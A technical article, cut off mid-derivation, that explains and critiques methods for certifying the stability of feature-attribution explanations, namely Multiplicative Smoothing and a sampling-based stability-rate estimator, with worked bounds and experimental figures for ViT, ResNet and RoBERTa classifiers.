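Hiding random pixels can replace adding noise, as Levine and Feizi (2019) show in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, one version keeps 45 pixels in each copy. If an attacker alters one pixel, the classification can change only for copies that keep that pixel, which are 45/784, or 5.7%, of all possible copies. No class can therefore gain or lose more than 5.7 percentage points of the vote. This version classified about 97% of the digits correctly, and for more than half of them it guaranteed the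 answer against any change to 8 pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply the same principle to datasets. They repeatedly delete random examples and analyse which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, then keep the parts found in nearly all the repetitions.

### Why added noise does not suit masks

Gaussian noise on the pixels is a poor way to get stability under masking. With the probabilities in the goldfish example, R is about 1.46σ, and revealing a mid-grey patch moves the image by about 24. The noise level σ would therefore have to be about 16, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so hardly anything in the picture would remain recognisable.

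Another option is to add the noise to the mask. Noise might raise a hidden patch's mask value from 0 to 0.3, and the base classifier would then see the patch at 30% of its brightness, even though it is supposed to be hidden.

Xue and colleagues state the requirement that this violates as *masking equivalence*. Write f(x) for the smoothed classifier's output on an input x, and g(x, α) for the output of a smoothing procedure that receives the complete input x and a mask α. The Lipschitz proof limits how g changes with α, but stability concerns what f does when someone gives it a masked input. A result about g carries over to f only if

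f(x⊙α) = g(x, α)

for every input and mask.

An example with one feature shows that g(x, α) and f(x⊙α) can differ. Let x = 1, let the mask α be 0, and let the noise always be 1. To compute g(x, α), the procedure adds the noise to the mask, which becomes 1, and runs the base classifier h on 1 × 1, so g(x, α) = h(1). The masked input x⊙α is 1 × 0 = 0. When f smooths that input, it starts from a mask of 1, which the noise raises to 2, but 0 × 2 is still 0, so f(x⊙α) = h(0). If h(1) is 0.9 and h(0) is 0.1, a guarantee about g does not usefully constrain f.

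Multiplying the mask by random zeros and ones avoids the leak, because a hidden feature stays at zero whatever the multiplier. This also works with some other fillers, such as a fixed colour or a patch's own average colour, because hiding the patch a second time changes nothing. The method can fail with an inpainting network. If the network paints a rose hip into a hidden region, the smoothing step treats it as part of the original image and shows it in some of the copies.

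Xue and colleagues also compared smoothing by random masking with smoothing by adding noise to the pixels, using 250 photographs. They revealed each unselected patch in turn and recorded how often the label stayed the same through all of these additions. It did so more often with random masking. The comparison is probably biased towards masking, because both smoothed classifiers used transformers that they had fine-tuned for masked images.

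### Multiplicative Smoothing

Xue and colleagues call their method Multiplicative Smoothing, or MuS. It has three steps:

1. Draw random masks that each keep any given feature with probability λ.
2. Apply each mask to the input and run the base classifier on the result.
3. Average the class probabilities over all the masks.

The smoothed classifier is f(x) = E[h(x⊙s)], where h is the original classifier and s is the random mask. If the mask keeps each patch with probability λ = ¼, a masked copy of a full 64-patch image shows 16 patches on average. If an explanation has already hidden all but 16 patches, a masked copy shows only 4 on average.

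The smoothed classifier is λ-Lipschitz in the mask, whatever the base classifier. Suppose two masks α and α′ differ in r features, and we apply the same random mask s on top of both. The base classifier receives different inputs only if s keeps at least one of those r features. Since s keeps each one with probability λ, this happens with probability at most λr. When it does, the outputs for any class differ by at most 1, because they are probabilities. Otherwise the outputs are identical. The smoothed classifier averages these outputs over s, so its outputs for α and α′ differ by at most λr.

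The step that adds up the r probabilities uses the union bound, which holds even if the features are not kept independently. For example, if two features each have probability λ = ¼ of being kept, the probability of keeping at least one is ¼ if they are always kept or hidden together, 7/16 if the choices are independent, and ½ if they are never both kept. None of these exceeds the bound of 2 × ¼ = ½.

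If the choices are independent, the exact probability is 1 − (1 − λ)^r. This is smaller than λr for r above 1, which allows somewhat larger radii. With a confidence gap of 0.85, independent masks guarantee the label for 4 added features instead of 3 at λ = 1/8, and for 8 instead of 6 at λ = 1/16. But computing the average exactly would take 2ⁿ runs of the base classifier.

Random masking also limits the confidence gap. When k features are selected, at most a fraction λk of the copies show any of them, and the rest are blank. If the photograph's label differs from the label of a blank image, the blank copies do not add to that label's lead. The gap is then at most λk, and dividing by 2λ gives an incremental radius of at most k/2. By the same argument, the decremental radius is at most n/2.

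When an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, these limits are 8 and 32. They add up to 40, but full stability requires the two radii to add up to at least 48, the number of unselected patches. MuS therefore cannot certify full stability for such an explanation at any λ. The explanation would have to select at least 22 patches for that to be possible.

### Exact averages from a small number of masks

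Since the proof does not need independence, Xue and colleagues could choose masks that make the average easy to compute. They adapted a technique from *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021), which deals with changes in pixel values. In its simplest form, the technique cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point for each pixel and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part it falls in. After this step, two images can differ at a pixel only if the cut falls between their original values. The proof again adds up probabilities, so the cuts need not be independent, and a single random number can determine all of them.

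Image files store a limited number of brightness levels, so only a limited number of cuts make a difference. A program can try them all, which makes the resulting certificates exact. In one comparison on small colour photographs, these certificates took 0.41 seconds per image, while smoothing with added noise took 13.44 seconds using 100,000 random copies.

This shortcut does not work with added noise. Levine and Feizi give the example of a classifier that outputs "yes" when one pixel is brighter than another by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so averaging over that number does not smooth the classifier. It still always outputs "yes" for the values 0.8 and 0.2, and never for 0.6 and 0.4.

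For masks, Xue and colleagues choose a number of copies, q, and a *seed vector* v, which holds one fixed number for each feature. The entries of v and the keep probability λ must be multiples of 1/q. A single random number u takes q equally spaced values, from 1/(2q) to 1 − 1/(2q). For each u, the mask keeps feature i if

(vᵢ + u) mod 1 ≤ λ

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. As u runs through its q values, the left-hand side also takes q equally spaced values, and exactly a share λ of them are small enough. Each feature is therefore visible in exactly a share λ of the masks, as the theorem requires.

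With four features, q = 4, λ = ¼ and the seed vector (0, ¼, ½, ¾), the masks are:

| u | (v + u) mod 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, 1/8 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 5/8 | 5/8, 7/8, 1/8, 3/8 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 7/8 | 7/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

Each mask keeps one feature, and four runs of the base classifier give the exact average. Independent masks would require 16 runs.

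The saving has a drawback, because the seed vector determines which features the base classifier receives together. If the input is the phrase "not a dull moment", these four masks show one word at a time. The base classifier never receives "not" and "dull" in the same copy, so the smoothed classifier becomes additive and cannot account for their combination. If the seed vector instead has four equal entries, one mask shows the whole phrase and the other three show nothing, so three quarters of the output is the same for every phrase. The Lipschitz theorem holds in both cases, but neither classifier is likely to be very useful.

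Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a seed can be unlucky, although they had not seen this in their experiments. More copies allow more varied combinations of patches. At λ = ¼ and q = 64, each of the 64 patches appears in 16 of the 64 copies. Xue and colleagues found 64 copies sufficient in practice, and 16 also worked well. The seed must stay fixed because a different seed gives a different classifier, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other.

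Each prediction of the smoothed classifier takes 64 runs of the base classifier, which is practical, but an explanation needs many predictions. With Kernel SHAP's default of 2,176 evaluations for 64 patches, one explanation takes 139,264 runs. The theorem holds for any selection, so an analyst could compute the scores on the base classifier and use the smoothed one only for the certificate, but the scores would then describe a different model from the one with the guarantee.

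### What smoothing does to an ordinary classifier

Smoothing can considerably change the predictions of a classifier that was not trained to handle masked inputs. The table shows the effect of independent masking with λ = ½ on the jagged three-feature classifier, whose explanation was unstable even with exact Shapley values. The classifier predicts class B when its output is below 0.5.

| Visible features | Probability of A, original | Probability of A, smoothed |
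|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

When only feature 1 is visible, half of the copies include it and half are blank, so the smoothed probability is the average of 0.8 and 0.1. For the full input, it is the average over all eight masks. The original classifier assigned A a probability of 90%, but the smoothed one predicts B.

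The explanation that selects feature 1 is still consistent, because feature 1 alone now also gives B. The confidence gaps are 0.10 for feature 1 alone and 0.05 for the full input. At λ = ½ the radii equal these gaps. Both are below 1, so the theorem certifies nothing. Revealing feature 3 does in fact flip the prediction, raising the probability of A from 0.45 to 0.525.

After smoothing, switching one feature changed the output by at most 0.35, down from 0.7 and well below the guaranteed limit of ½. But smoothing shrank the confidence gaps even more. Jin and colleagues show that when an effect requires t particular features to be visible together, independent masking multiplies it by λᵗ. In this classifier, showing features 1 and 2 together lowers the probability of A by 0.5 relative to the sum of their separate effects. This combined effect shrinks to 0.125 at λ = ½ and to about 0.03 at λ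 = ¼. A classifier that relies on combinations of features therefore loses much of what it has learned.

The example also shows how much the seed can matter when q is small. With q = 2, structured masks give the full input a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the seed, so the predicted class can be A or B. The average over all possible seeds is 0.475, the same as with independent masking.

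The usual remedy is to train the base classifier on masked inputs like those it will receive. Levine and Feizi trained theirs on images with hidden pixels, which they encoded differently from black pixels. Xue and colleagues instead set hidden features to zero, which in an image makes a hidden pixel look the same as a black one.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their models for five passes through the training data, separately for each λ. Each training input appeared with two random masks, one based on a share λ of the features and the other on λ/2. The λ/2 mask was meant to account for explanations, which hide some features before smoothing hides more. The paper describes λ and λ/2 as the shares set to zero, but they are presumably the shares kept. Otherwise, training for λ = 1, which means no smoothing, would have used blank inputs.

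Even on that reading, training hides fewer patches than certification does. At λ = ¼, the harsher training mask keeps about 8 of 64 patches, while the masked copies that determine the incremental radius of a 16-patch explanation keep about 4. Training with fewer visible patches might therefore increase the certified radii, although it could also make the classifier less accurate on images with more patches visible.

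Fine-tuning and smoothing both change the model. As Jin and colleagues emphasise, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. A bank that wants certified explanations of its credit decisions would have to make those decisions with the smoothed classifier.

### Adding features until the radii are large enough

Keeping the top quarter of the features is an arbitrary choice, and the resulting selection may not reach the desired radius. Xue and colleagues therefore also describe a greedy procedure, which lets the certificate determine the number of features:

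1. Choose the incremental and decremental radii that the explanation should have.
2. Rank the features by their LIME or SHAP scores, and start with an empty selection.
3. Add the highest-ranked feature that is not yet selected.
4. Check whether the selection is consistent and has both radii. If so, stop; otherwise, return to step 3.

Suppose we want a radius of 1 in both directions at λ = 1/8. Both confidence gaps must then exceed 0.25. If the top five patches give a gap of 0.18 and the top six give 0.27, with the same label as the full image, the procedure stops at six, provided the full image's gap also exceeds 0.25. If a photograph's label differs from that of a blank image, the procedure must select at least three patches, because the incremental radius is at most half the number of selected patches.

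Each check takes 64 runs of the base classifier when q = 64, so a photograph with 64 patches needs at most about 4,100 runs after the scoring. An analyst can avoid most of these runs by checking the decremental radius first. If it is too small, adding features cannot improve it, and the procedure would continue until it had selected all 64 patches.

The procedure finds the shortest sufficient selection in the given order, which may not be the smallest overall. If two patches support the prediction only when both are present, and the scores rank one 5th and the other 30th, the selection may grow to 30 patches even though a much smaller set would have been sufficient.

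## What smoothing certifies in practice, and its limits

Adding one patch can change an ordinary classifier's label even when its confidence is high. In the goldfish photograph, the Vision Transformer that Xue and colleagues tested gave "Goldfish" a probability of 95.86% and "Axolotl" 1.62% when only the selected patches were visible. One more patch raised "Axolotl" to 55.14% and cut "Goldfish" to 30.24%. For this classifier λ is therefore at least 0.66, so even a confidence gap of 0.94 gives a radius of at most 0.72, which is less than one added patch. With a smoothed classifier at λ = 1/8, one added patch can change each probability by at most 0.125, but the classifier has to recognise the goldfish from about an eighth of the patches at a time.

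### The 2023 experiments

Xue and colleagues tested MuS on three base classifiers. A Vision Transformer and a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs, divided into 64 patches, and RoBERTa, a language model, classified the sentiment of tweets from the TweetEval collection. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on masked inputs at five values of λ between 1/8 and 1, producing 15 models, and generally smoothed each model with 64 structured masks.

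The attribution scores came from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and vanilla gradients, a method that scores a feature by how fast the output changes with its value. The explanations kept the top eighth, quarter or three eighths of the features.

Computing a certificate requires only two smoothed predictions, one for the selected features and one for the full input. With 64 masks each, that is 128 runs of the base classifier. Xue and colleagues computed certificates for 2,000 inputs per dataset, but they searched for masks that change the label for only 250 because the search takes much longer.

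### How much the certificates covered

The DebugML blog reports that with the Vision Transformer, SHAP's top quarter of features and λ = 1/8, about 20% of the photographs had a consistent explanation with a certified incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. That is about 1,500 of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph.

That conversion is misleading because the masks reveal only whole patches, and one patch is 1.6% of the image. A radius of 1% is 0.64 patches, which requires a confidence gap of 0.16, while a guarantee for one added patch requires a gap of 0.25. A photograph can therefore be among the 20% without a guarantee for even one added patch, so the share with a usable certificate was at most about 20% and probably lower. For the other 80%, either the selected patches gave a different class from the full photograph or the gap was below 0.16.

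Decremental radii were larger than incremental ones. Xue and colleagues explain that the base classifier receives more of the input when smoothing starts from the full photograph (at λ = 1/8, an average of 8 patches per copy instead of 2). Using more masks also generally improved the results, but required proportionally more computation.

### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most of all for ResNet-50. Xue and colleagues suspect that transformers handle missing features better, and they describe the overall loss of accuracy as small. Jin and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later called the trade-off severe.

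An early draft by Jin and colleagues gives accuracies for two models smoothed with 64 independent random masks. A Vision Transformer classified 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and RoBERTa assigned each tweet to one of four emotions.

| λ | Ceiling on the certified radius | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0.5 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
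| 1/4 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

At λ = 1/4, the Vision Transformer lost 23 percentage points of accuracy, and its certificates covered at most two added patches. RoBERTa lost more than half its accuracy, leaving it not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The tweets averaged 28 tokens, so a typical masked copy kept about 7, which may be too few to convey an emotion.

These figures probably overstate how much smoothing harms Xue and colleagues' models, because Jin and colleagues used classifiers that weren't fine-tuned on masked inputs. The two sets of results are compatible, since smoothing can severely degrade a finished model and fine-tuning recovers some of the loss. However, with fine-tuning, a user who wants a larger radius has to train and validate another classifier for the smaller λ.

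### Certified radii and attacked radii

Xue and colleagues also searched for masks that change the label, using a black-box attack, which tries many alterations and observes only the model's outputs. The label often survived at radii as large as half of the input, or 32 of 64 patches, while a certificate at λ = 1/8 cannot exceed 4 patches. They conclude that the certified analysis is quite conservative.

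The true radius lies between the two figures, because the certificate gives a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound. No search can try more than a tiny fraction of the ways to add up to 32 patches, so a better search might find a harmful mask with fewer added patches. The attack also used 16 masks per prediction instead of 64, so it tested a slightly different smoothed classifier from the one with the certificates.

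### Small differences between explanation methods

The greedy procedure, which adds features in order of their scores until the certificate is large enough, can be used to compare explanation methods. Xue and colleagues ran it on 250 inputs per model and recorded the share of features needed for consistency and a radius of 1 in both directions. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and vanilla gradients the most. SHAP's top features also generally gave higher accuracy than the same number chosen by another method. But many of the results were close, especially for the two image classifiers, and Xue and colleagues do not consider them decisive.

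The low ceiling may be part of the reason, since at λ = 1/4 a guarantee can in practice cover at most one added patch. Explanations that leave the classifier with gaps of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same one-patch guarantee.

### What the ceiling of 1/(2λ) rules out

The largest radius MuS can certify depends on λ, not on the number of features. At λ = 1/8 it is 4 features, which is 6% of a photograph with 64 patches, 2% of one with 196 patches and 14% of a 28-token tweet. This may help explain why Jin and colleagues found that, for RoBERTa at small radii, MuS certificates were competitive with their own sampling method only at λ = 1/8. Larger patches increase the certified share of the image but make the explanation coarser.

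Full stability is far out of reach. For an explanation of 16 out of 64 patches, raising the ceiling on the certified radius to the required 24 means setting λ to at most 1/48. Copies of the explanation would then show, on average, a third of one patch or less. Even with the higher ceiling, the blank copies would keep the gap between the top two classes too small, unless the photograph has the same label as a blank image.

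### A tighter bound for independent masks

Some of this conservatism comes from the proof, and a sharper proof is possible when the masks are independent. The two bounds below do not come from Xue and colleagues or from Jin and colleagues, so the full derivation follows.

Suppose r features join the selection, and write β = (1 − λ)^r for the probability that a random mask hides all of them. In that share of the copies, the base classifier receives the same input as before. Because the masks are independent, hiding the new features has no influence on which selected features are visible. The average outputs over these copies are therefore still p_A for the leading class A and p_B for a rival B. In the remaining copies at least one new feature is visible, and in the worst case the base classifier gives B a probability of 1 every time. After the addition,

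- the probability of A is at least βp_A
- the probability of B is at most βp_B + (1 − β)

Class A keeps its lead if the first number is larger than the second. With g = p_A − p_B for the confidence gap, that condition becomes

(1 − λ)^r > 1/(1 + g)

At λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.667. The left-hand side is 0.670 for three added features and 0.586 for four, so the bound guarantees that the label won't change when three features are added, but not four. Xue and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 2, where a tie is still possible.

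The improvement has two sources. The first is using the exact probability 1 − β in place of λr. The second is a tighter bound on how much A and B can change in the changed copies. A averages p_A in those copies beforehand, so it can lose at most p_A on average, and B can gain at most 1 − p_B. The Lipschitz proof instead allows A to lose a full point and B to gain a full point in every changed copy.

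### Why the smoothed outputs cannot justify a larger radius

No better bound is possible from only λ and the smoothed probabilities for the selected features. For example, a base classifier might give A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.2 when no unselected patch is visible, but give B a probability of 1 if any unselected patch appears. For the selected patches alone, the smoothed probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, a gap of 0.5.

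At λ = 1/8, adding three patches changes the smoothed outputs to 0.469 for A and 0.464 for B, so A narrowly keeps its lead. Adding a fourth changes them to 0.410 and 0.531, and the label switches to B. A second base classifier could return 0.7 and 0.2 for every input. Its label would never change, yet its smoothed outputs for the original selection would match the first classifier's. A certificate that the label is stable when four patches are added would therefore hold for the second classifier but not the first.

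A better proof of this kind would therefore only slightly narrow the difference between certified and attacked incremental radii. Even with a gap of 1, the new bound covers only 5 added patches at λ = 1/8, far short of 32. The remaining difference must come from weak attacks or from real classifiers being more stable than the worst case. A certificate would need more information about the base classifier than its average outputs to make use of that extra stability.

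### A larger gain when features disappear

The same reasoning gives a much larger improvement for decremental stability. Suppose r features disappear from the full input, whose confidence gap is g. A share β of the full input's copies already hid all of those features. The average over these copies is exactly what the smoothed classifier returns once the features are gone. The other copies can contribute at most 1 − β to A's lead over any rival. If the lead is larger than that, some of it must come from the copies that hid the features, so A is still ahead after they disappear. The condition is

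(1 − λ)^r > 1 − g

The table shows how many features each bound covers at a gap of 0.85. The Lipschitz formula gives the same number in both directions.

| λ | Average patches visible in a copy of the full image | Lipschitz formula | Independent masks, features added | Independent masks, features hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 29 |

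The ceiling of 1/(2λ) therefore comes from the Lipschitz formula, not from random masking itself. For hidden features, the new bound has no fixed ceiling at a given λ, because the right-hand side approaches 0 as the gap approaches 1.

These bounds make full stability possible in principle for an explanation that selects 16 of 64 patches. At λ = 1/16, a gap of about 0.57 on the selected patches covers 7 added patches, and a gap of about 0.93 on the full photograph covers 41 hidden ones, which together account for all 48 unselected patches. The first gap is close to the limit, because 36% of the explanation's copies are blank and the gap for a label that differs from the blank image's therefore cannot exceed 0.64. Few photographs are likely to meet both requirements, since the base classifier would have to recognise the photograph almost without fail from about four random patches, and usually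 from the one or two selected patches visible in the explanation's non-blank copies.

Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, names credit scoring, medical prognosis and actuarial science as fields where full stability would be desirable, because risk scores there often rise steadily as more factors are added. Tables in these fields often have far fewer than 64 columns, which makes the requirement easier to meet. For example, with 8 columns and 4 selected, the two radii only have to add up to 4.

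With independent masks, a program would have to estimate the gap on the full photograph from a random sample, so the certificate would have a small chance of being wrong.

Structured masks avoid the sampling, but the new bounds do not apply to them, because the copies that would show a new patch may be exactly the ones in which A did best. The separate outputs can still give a tighter bound than the Lipschitz formula. With 64 structured copies and λ = 1/8, a given patch would appear in 8 known copies. If A leads its rival by 0.5 in each of these, adding the patch can at worst turn each lead into a deficit of 1, which lowers the overall lead by 8 × 1.5/64, or 0.19. The Lipschitz formula allows for a fall of 0.25. This refinement needs no further runs of the base classifier.

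### Stable labels from a distorted model

Even with a tighter proof, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier with the filler used in smoothing. Each of that classifier's predictions is an average over heavily masked copies of the input, so any missingness bias affects all of them, including those for complete inputs. For example, if black patches push a tumour classifier towards "healthy", the heavily smoothed version might label almost every scan "healthy" with a large confidence gap, and its explanations would then receive strong certificates.

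For this reason, the share of inputs with a given certified radius is a poor measure of success on its own. Xue and colleagues also report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and has the required decremental radius. This measure would reveal the tumour classifier's failure, because the scans with tumours would not count towards its score.

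### Checking small radii directly

The radii that MuS can certify for photographs with 64 patches are small enough to check by trying every mask. Xue and colleagues did this themselves for a radius of 1, both in their comparison with added noise and when they tested ResNet-50 models trained on images altered to fool them, with and without MuS. (The noise comparison was harsh on the noise. At λ = 1/8 it ranged from −4 to 4, which would swamp pixel values between 0 and 1.)

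The same check works on the original classifier, without smoothing or fine-tuning. With 16 of 64 patches selected, the number of masks to try is:

| Incremental radius | Runs of the original classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 1,176 |
| 3 | 18,472 |
| 4 | 213,052 |

Directly checking stability at radius 2, the largest radius MuS can certify at λ = 1/4, takes about half as many model runs as Kernel SHAP uses by default to compute the explanation. The result is exact and applies to the original model, with no loss of accuracy. At radius 3, MuS needs only 64 runs for an incremental certificate, almost 300 times fewer than the direct check, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed model.

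Direct checking cannot make an unstable explanation stable. For the goldfish, it would find the patch that produces "Axolotl" within 48 runs, but the user would still have an explanation that fails. Smoothing replaces the classifier with one that cannot change so abruptly, which is useful if the owner is willing to deploy the replacement. In 2023 Xue and colleagues knew of no other viable way to guarantee stability, and in May 2025 Jin and colleagues still described MuS as the only certification algorithm for it besides their own. For radii well beyond 4, trying every mask soon becomes impractical, and the Lipschitz formula requires such heavy smoothing that the classifier receives little of the image.

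## Estimating stability by sampling, without changing the model

When there are too many masks to try them all, a random sample can still show how often the prediction changes. Jin and colleagues presented a method based on this idea at NeurIPS 2025. It works on the original classifier, without smoothing or retraining, but it only estimates how many masks change the prediction and doesn't guarantee that none do.

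### The stability rate

Jin and colleagues define the *stability rate* of an explanation at radius r as

τ_r = Pr[f(x⊙α) ≅ f(x⊙φ(x))]

Here α is drawn uniformly from the masks that show all the selected features and at most r others. They call stability measured this way *soft stability*. An explanation is incrementally stable, which they call hard stable, exactly when the rate is 1.

The stability rate can rise with the radius, whereas an explanation that fails hard stability at radius 1 also fails it at every larger radius. For example, when feature 1 is the explanation in the jagged three-feature classifier, adding feature 2 changes the class from A to B, while adding feature 3, or both features 2 and 3, leaves it at A. Radius 1 covers three masks, including the selection itself, and two of them give A, so τ₁ is 2/3. Radius 2 adds a fourth mask, which also gives A, so τ₂ is 3/4.

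The rate can distinguish explanations that a yes-or-no test would treat alike. In a DebugML example, LIME and SHAP select similar-looking patches of a photograph, but τ₂ is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's. Neither selection is hard stable at radius 2, but adding one or two random patches usually changes the predicted label for LIME's selection and usually preserves it for SHAP's.

### The sampling algorithm

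The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates the rate as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the selected features alone and record the class.
2. Pick the number of features to add, j, between 0 and r. The probability of each j is its share of all the permitted masks, C(n − k, j) divided by the total.
3. Reveal j unselected features at random and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N results. The estimate τ̂_r is the share that match the recorded class.

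Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the error:

Pr[|τ̂_r − τ_r| > ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the analyst needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 149.8, so 150 samples are enough to get within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features the input has, just as a random sample of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

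An early draft by Jin and colleagues includes a SHAP explanation of a model's prediction for a photograph of a cardoon. The estimated stability rate for adding up to four patches was 96.7%, which corresponds to 145 of 150 masks, so the true rate is probably at least 86.7%. Kernel SHAP by default runs the model 2,440 times to compute the scores for a photograph with 196 patches, so 150 more runs add about 6% to the number of runs.

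The number of samples, N, grows with 1/ε², so getting within 0.01 of the true rate takes 14,979 samples. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer samples. The 90% applies to each estimate separately, so among 2,000 photographs as many as 200 estimates could be expected to miss by more than 0.1. An analyst who wants 90% confidence that all 2,000 estimates are within 0.1 can divide δ by 2,000, which raises N only from 150 to 530.

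### Why a perfect sample does not prove hard stability

SCA also has a "hard" variant, which asks whether every sampled mask keeps the prediction. If the true rate were below 1 − ε, the probability that all N masks keep it would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The analyst therefore needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

which is 22 samples for ε = δ = 0.1. If all 22 keep the class, the analyst can be 90% confident that the stability rate is at least 90%. DebugML and the paper both describe this as certifying hard stability, but hard stability requires a rate of exactly 1.

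The difference matters in the setting of Jin and colleagues' image experiments, where the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches. At radius 3, the 147 unselected patches allow 1 + 147 + 10,731 + 518,665 = 529,544 masks. Suppose one unselected patch flips the class whenever it appears. The explanation then fails at radius 1. But the patch appears in only 10,732 of the masks, so τ₃ is still 98.0%, and 22 random masks all miss the patch 64% of the time. With 150 samples, the number Jin and colleagues used for both variants, the chance of a pass falls to 5%.

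The table compares this fault with two others. The last two columns give the probability that every sampled mask keeps the class.

| Hypothetical fault | τ₃ | 22 samples | 150 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch flips the class whenever it appears | 98.0% | 64% | 5% |
| Every patch flips the class when added alone, but no two or three do together | 99.97% | 99% | 96% |
| One particular set of three patches flips the class | 99.9998% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

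The second fault is extreme, since adding any single patch changes the class. It hardly lowers τ₃ because about 98% of the masks add exactly three patches, so sampling at radius 3 rarely tests smaller additions. Testing each of the 147 patches individually takes 147 runs, fewer than SCA's 150 samples, and is certain to find either of the first two faults.

For the third fault, sampling is worse than checking every mask. Bringing ε below 1/529,544, still with 90% confidence, would take about 1.2 million samples, more than twice the number of masks. It therefore makes sense to check radius 1 exhaustively and sample only at radii where an exhaustive check would take too much computation.

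Jin and colleagues mention another definition, which estimates a separate rate for adding exactly one feature, exactly two, and so on, and takes the lowest. This would reveal the second fault, because the rate for adding one patch would be 0. It would barely help with the first, because the lowest of the three rates is still 98.0%.

At large radii, uniform sampling mostly draws masks that add about half of the unselected features, because most of the possible masks do. At radius 100, a typical sample adds about 74 of the 147 patches, and about 95% of samples add between 62 and 85. Raising the radius from 100 to 147 therefore changes the rate very little. A high τ₁₀₀ is evidence about adding around 74 patches rather than 100, and a curve that stays flat at large radii is partly a result of the sampling method.

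### The 2025 experiments

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a Vision Transformer, ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 for images, and on RoBERTa for text. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, and 10,653 tweets from six TweetEval tasks that included recognising emotion, irony and hate speech. The features were the 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in each photograph and the tokens in each tweet.

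The explanations came from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA (another gradient-based method), and a random baseline. Each selection was the top quarter of the features.

On the images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. LIME and SHAP may have done better than the gradient-based methods because they compute their scores by hiding features, as the test does, while gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the full input. For RoBERTa, Jin and colleagues found smaller differences between the methods.

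The text results are also harder to interpret at large radii. Tweets in the emotion task averaged 28 tokens, which leaves about 21 to add after selecting a quarter. When a tweet had too few tokens for a given radius, Jin and colleagues repeated its last available rate, so much of the curve at large radii repeats earlier measurements.

A high stability rate, like incremental stability, does not imply consistency, so stability rates and consistency are best reported together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on how the analyst masks features and how many features the explanation selects. They also acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

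### The comparison with Multiplicative Smoothing

MuS, Xue and colleagues' smoothing method, cannot certify stability beyond a radius of 1/(2λ). SCA gave informative results at much larger radii, up to two orders of magnitude larger for the Vision Transformer, according to an early draft by Jin and colleagues. On images, the stability rates also distinguished between explanation methods, which the MuS certificates barely did.

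The two sets of curves measure different things, however. The SCA curves show the average share of masks that keep the prediction. For MuS, Jin and colleagues plotted the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least r, which requires a proof covering every mask within that radius. If each of the 2,000 photographs had one patch that flips the class whenever it appears, the average stability rate at radius 3 would be 98%, but no photograph could have a valid hard certificate. Much of SCA's advantage therefore comes from measuring a weaker property.

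Even so, a bank that cannot replace its credit model with a smoothed one may find an estimate of how often an explanation fails more useful than a proof about the smoothed model. The bank would still need another method if it could not accept even one harmful combination.

### Mild smoothing

SCA does not need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, which keeps each feature with a probability λ of at least ½, often raised the stability rate. Smoothing this mild is too weak for a useful MuS certificate. They tested mild smoothing on 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, averaging each prediction over 32 independent random masks. With SCA's 150 samples, one estimate for a classifier smoothed this way takes 4,800 runs of the base model.

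Smoothing generally improved the rates, most clearly for the two ResNets, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer. In the early draft, which used only 50 photographs and 50 tweets, Jin and colleagues noted that stronger smoothing did not always bring a larger gain. Both versions of the experiment used random selections of a quarter of the features, so they do not show how much mild smoothing helps selections made by LIME and SHAP.

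Mild smoothing also reduces accuracy. At λ = ½, the strongest setting that counts as mild, the Vision Transformer in the early draft lost about 8 percentage points, nearly doubling its error rate, and RoBERTa lost about 11. Jin and colleagues' description of the trade-off for mild smoothing as "minor" fits only values of λ closer to 1.

A higher stability rate is not in itself an improvement. At λ = 0, every input receives the same label, so every explanation has a stability rate of 100%.

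### Why smoothing weakens combinations of features

To explain the gains, Jin and colleagues turned to Boolean function analysis, the study of functions whose inputs are lists of zeros and ones. Once the input x is fixed, a class probability depends only on the mask, so it is such a function. Call it h(α). It can always be written as a sum over groups of features T:

h(α) = Σ_T w(T) × 1_T(α)

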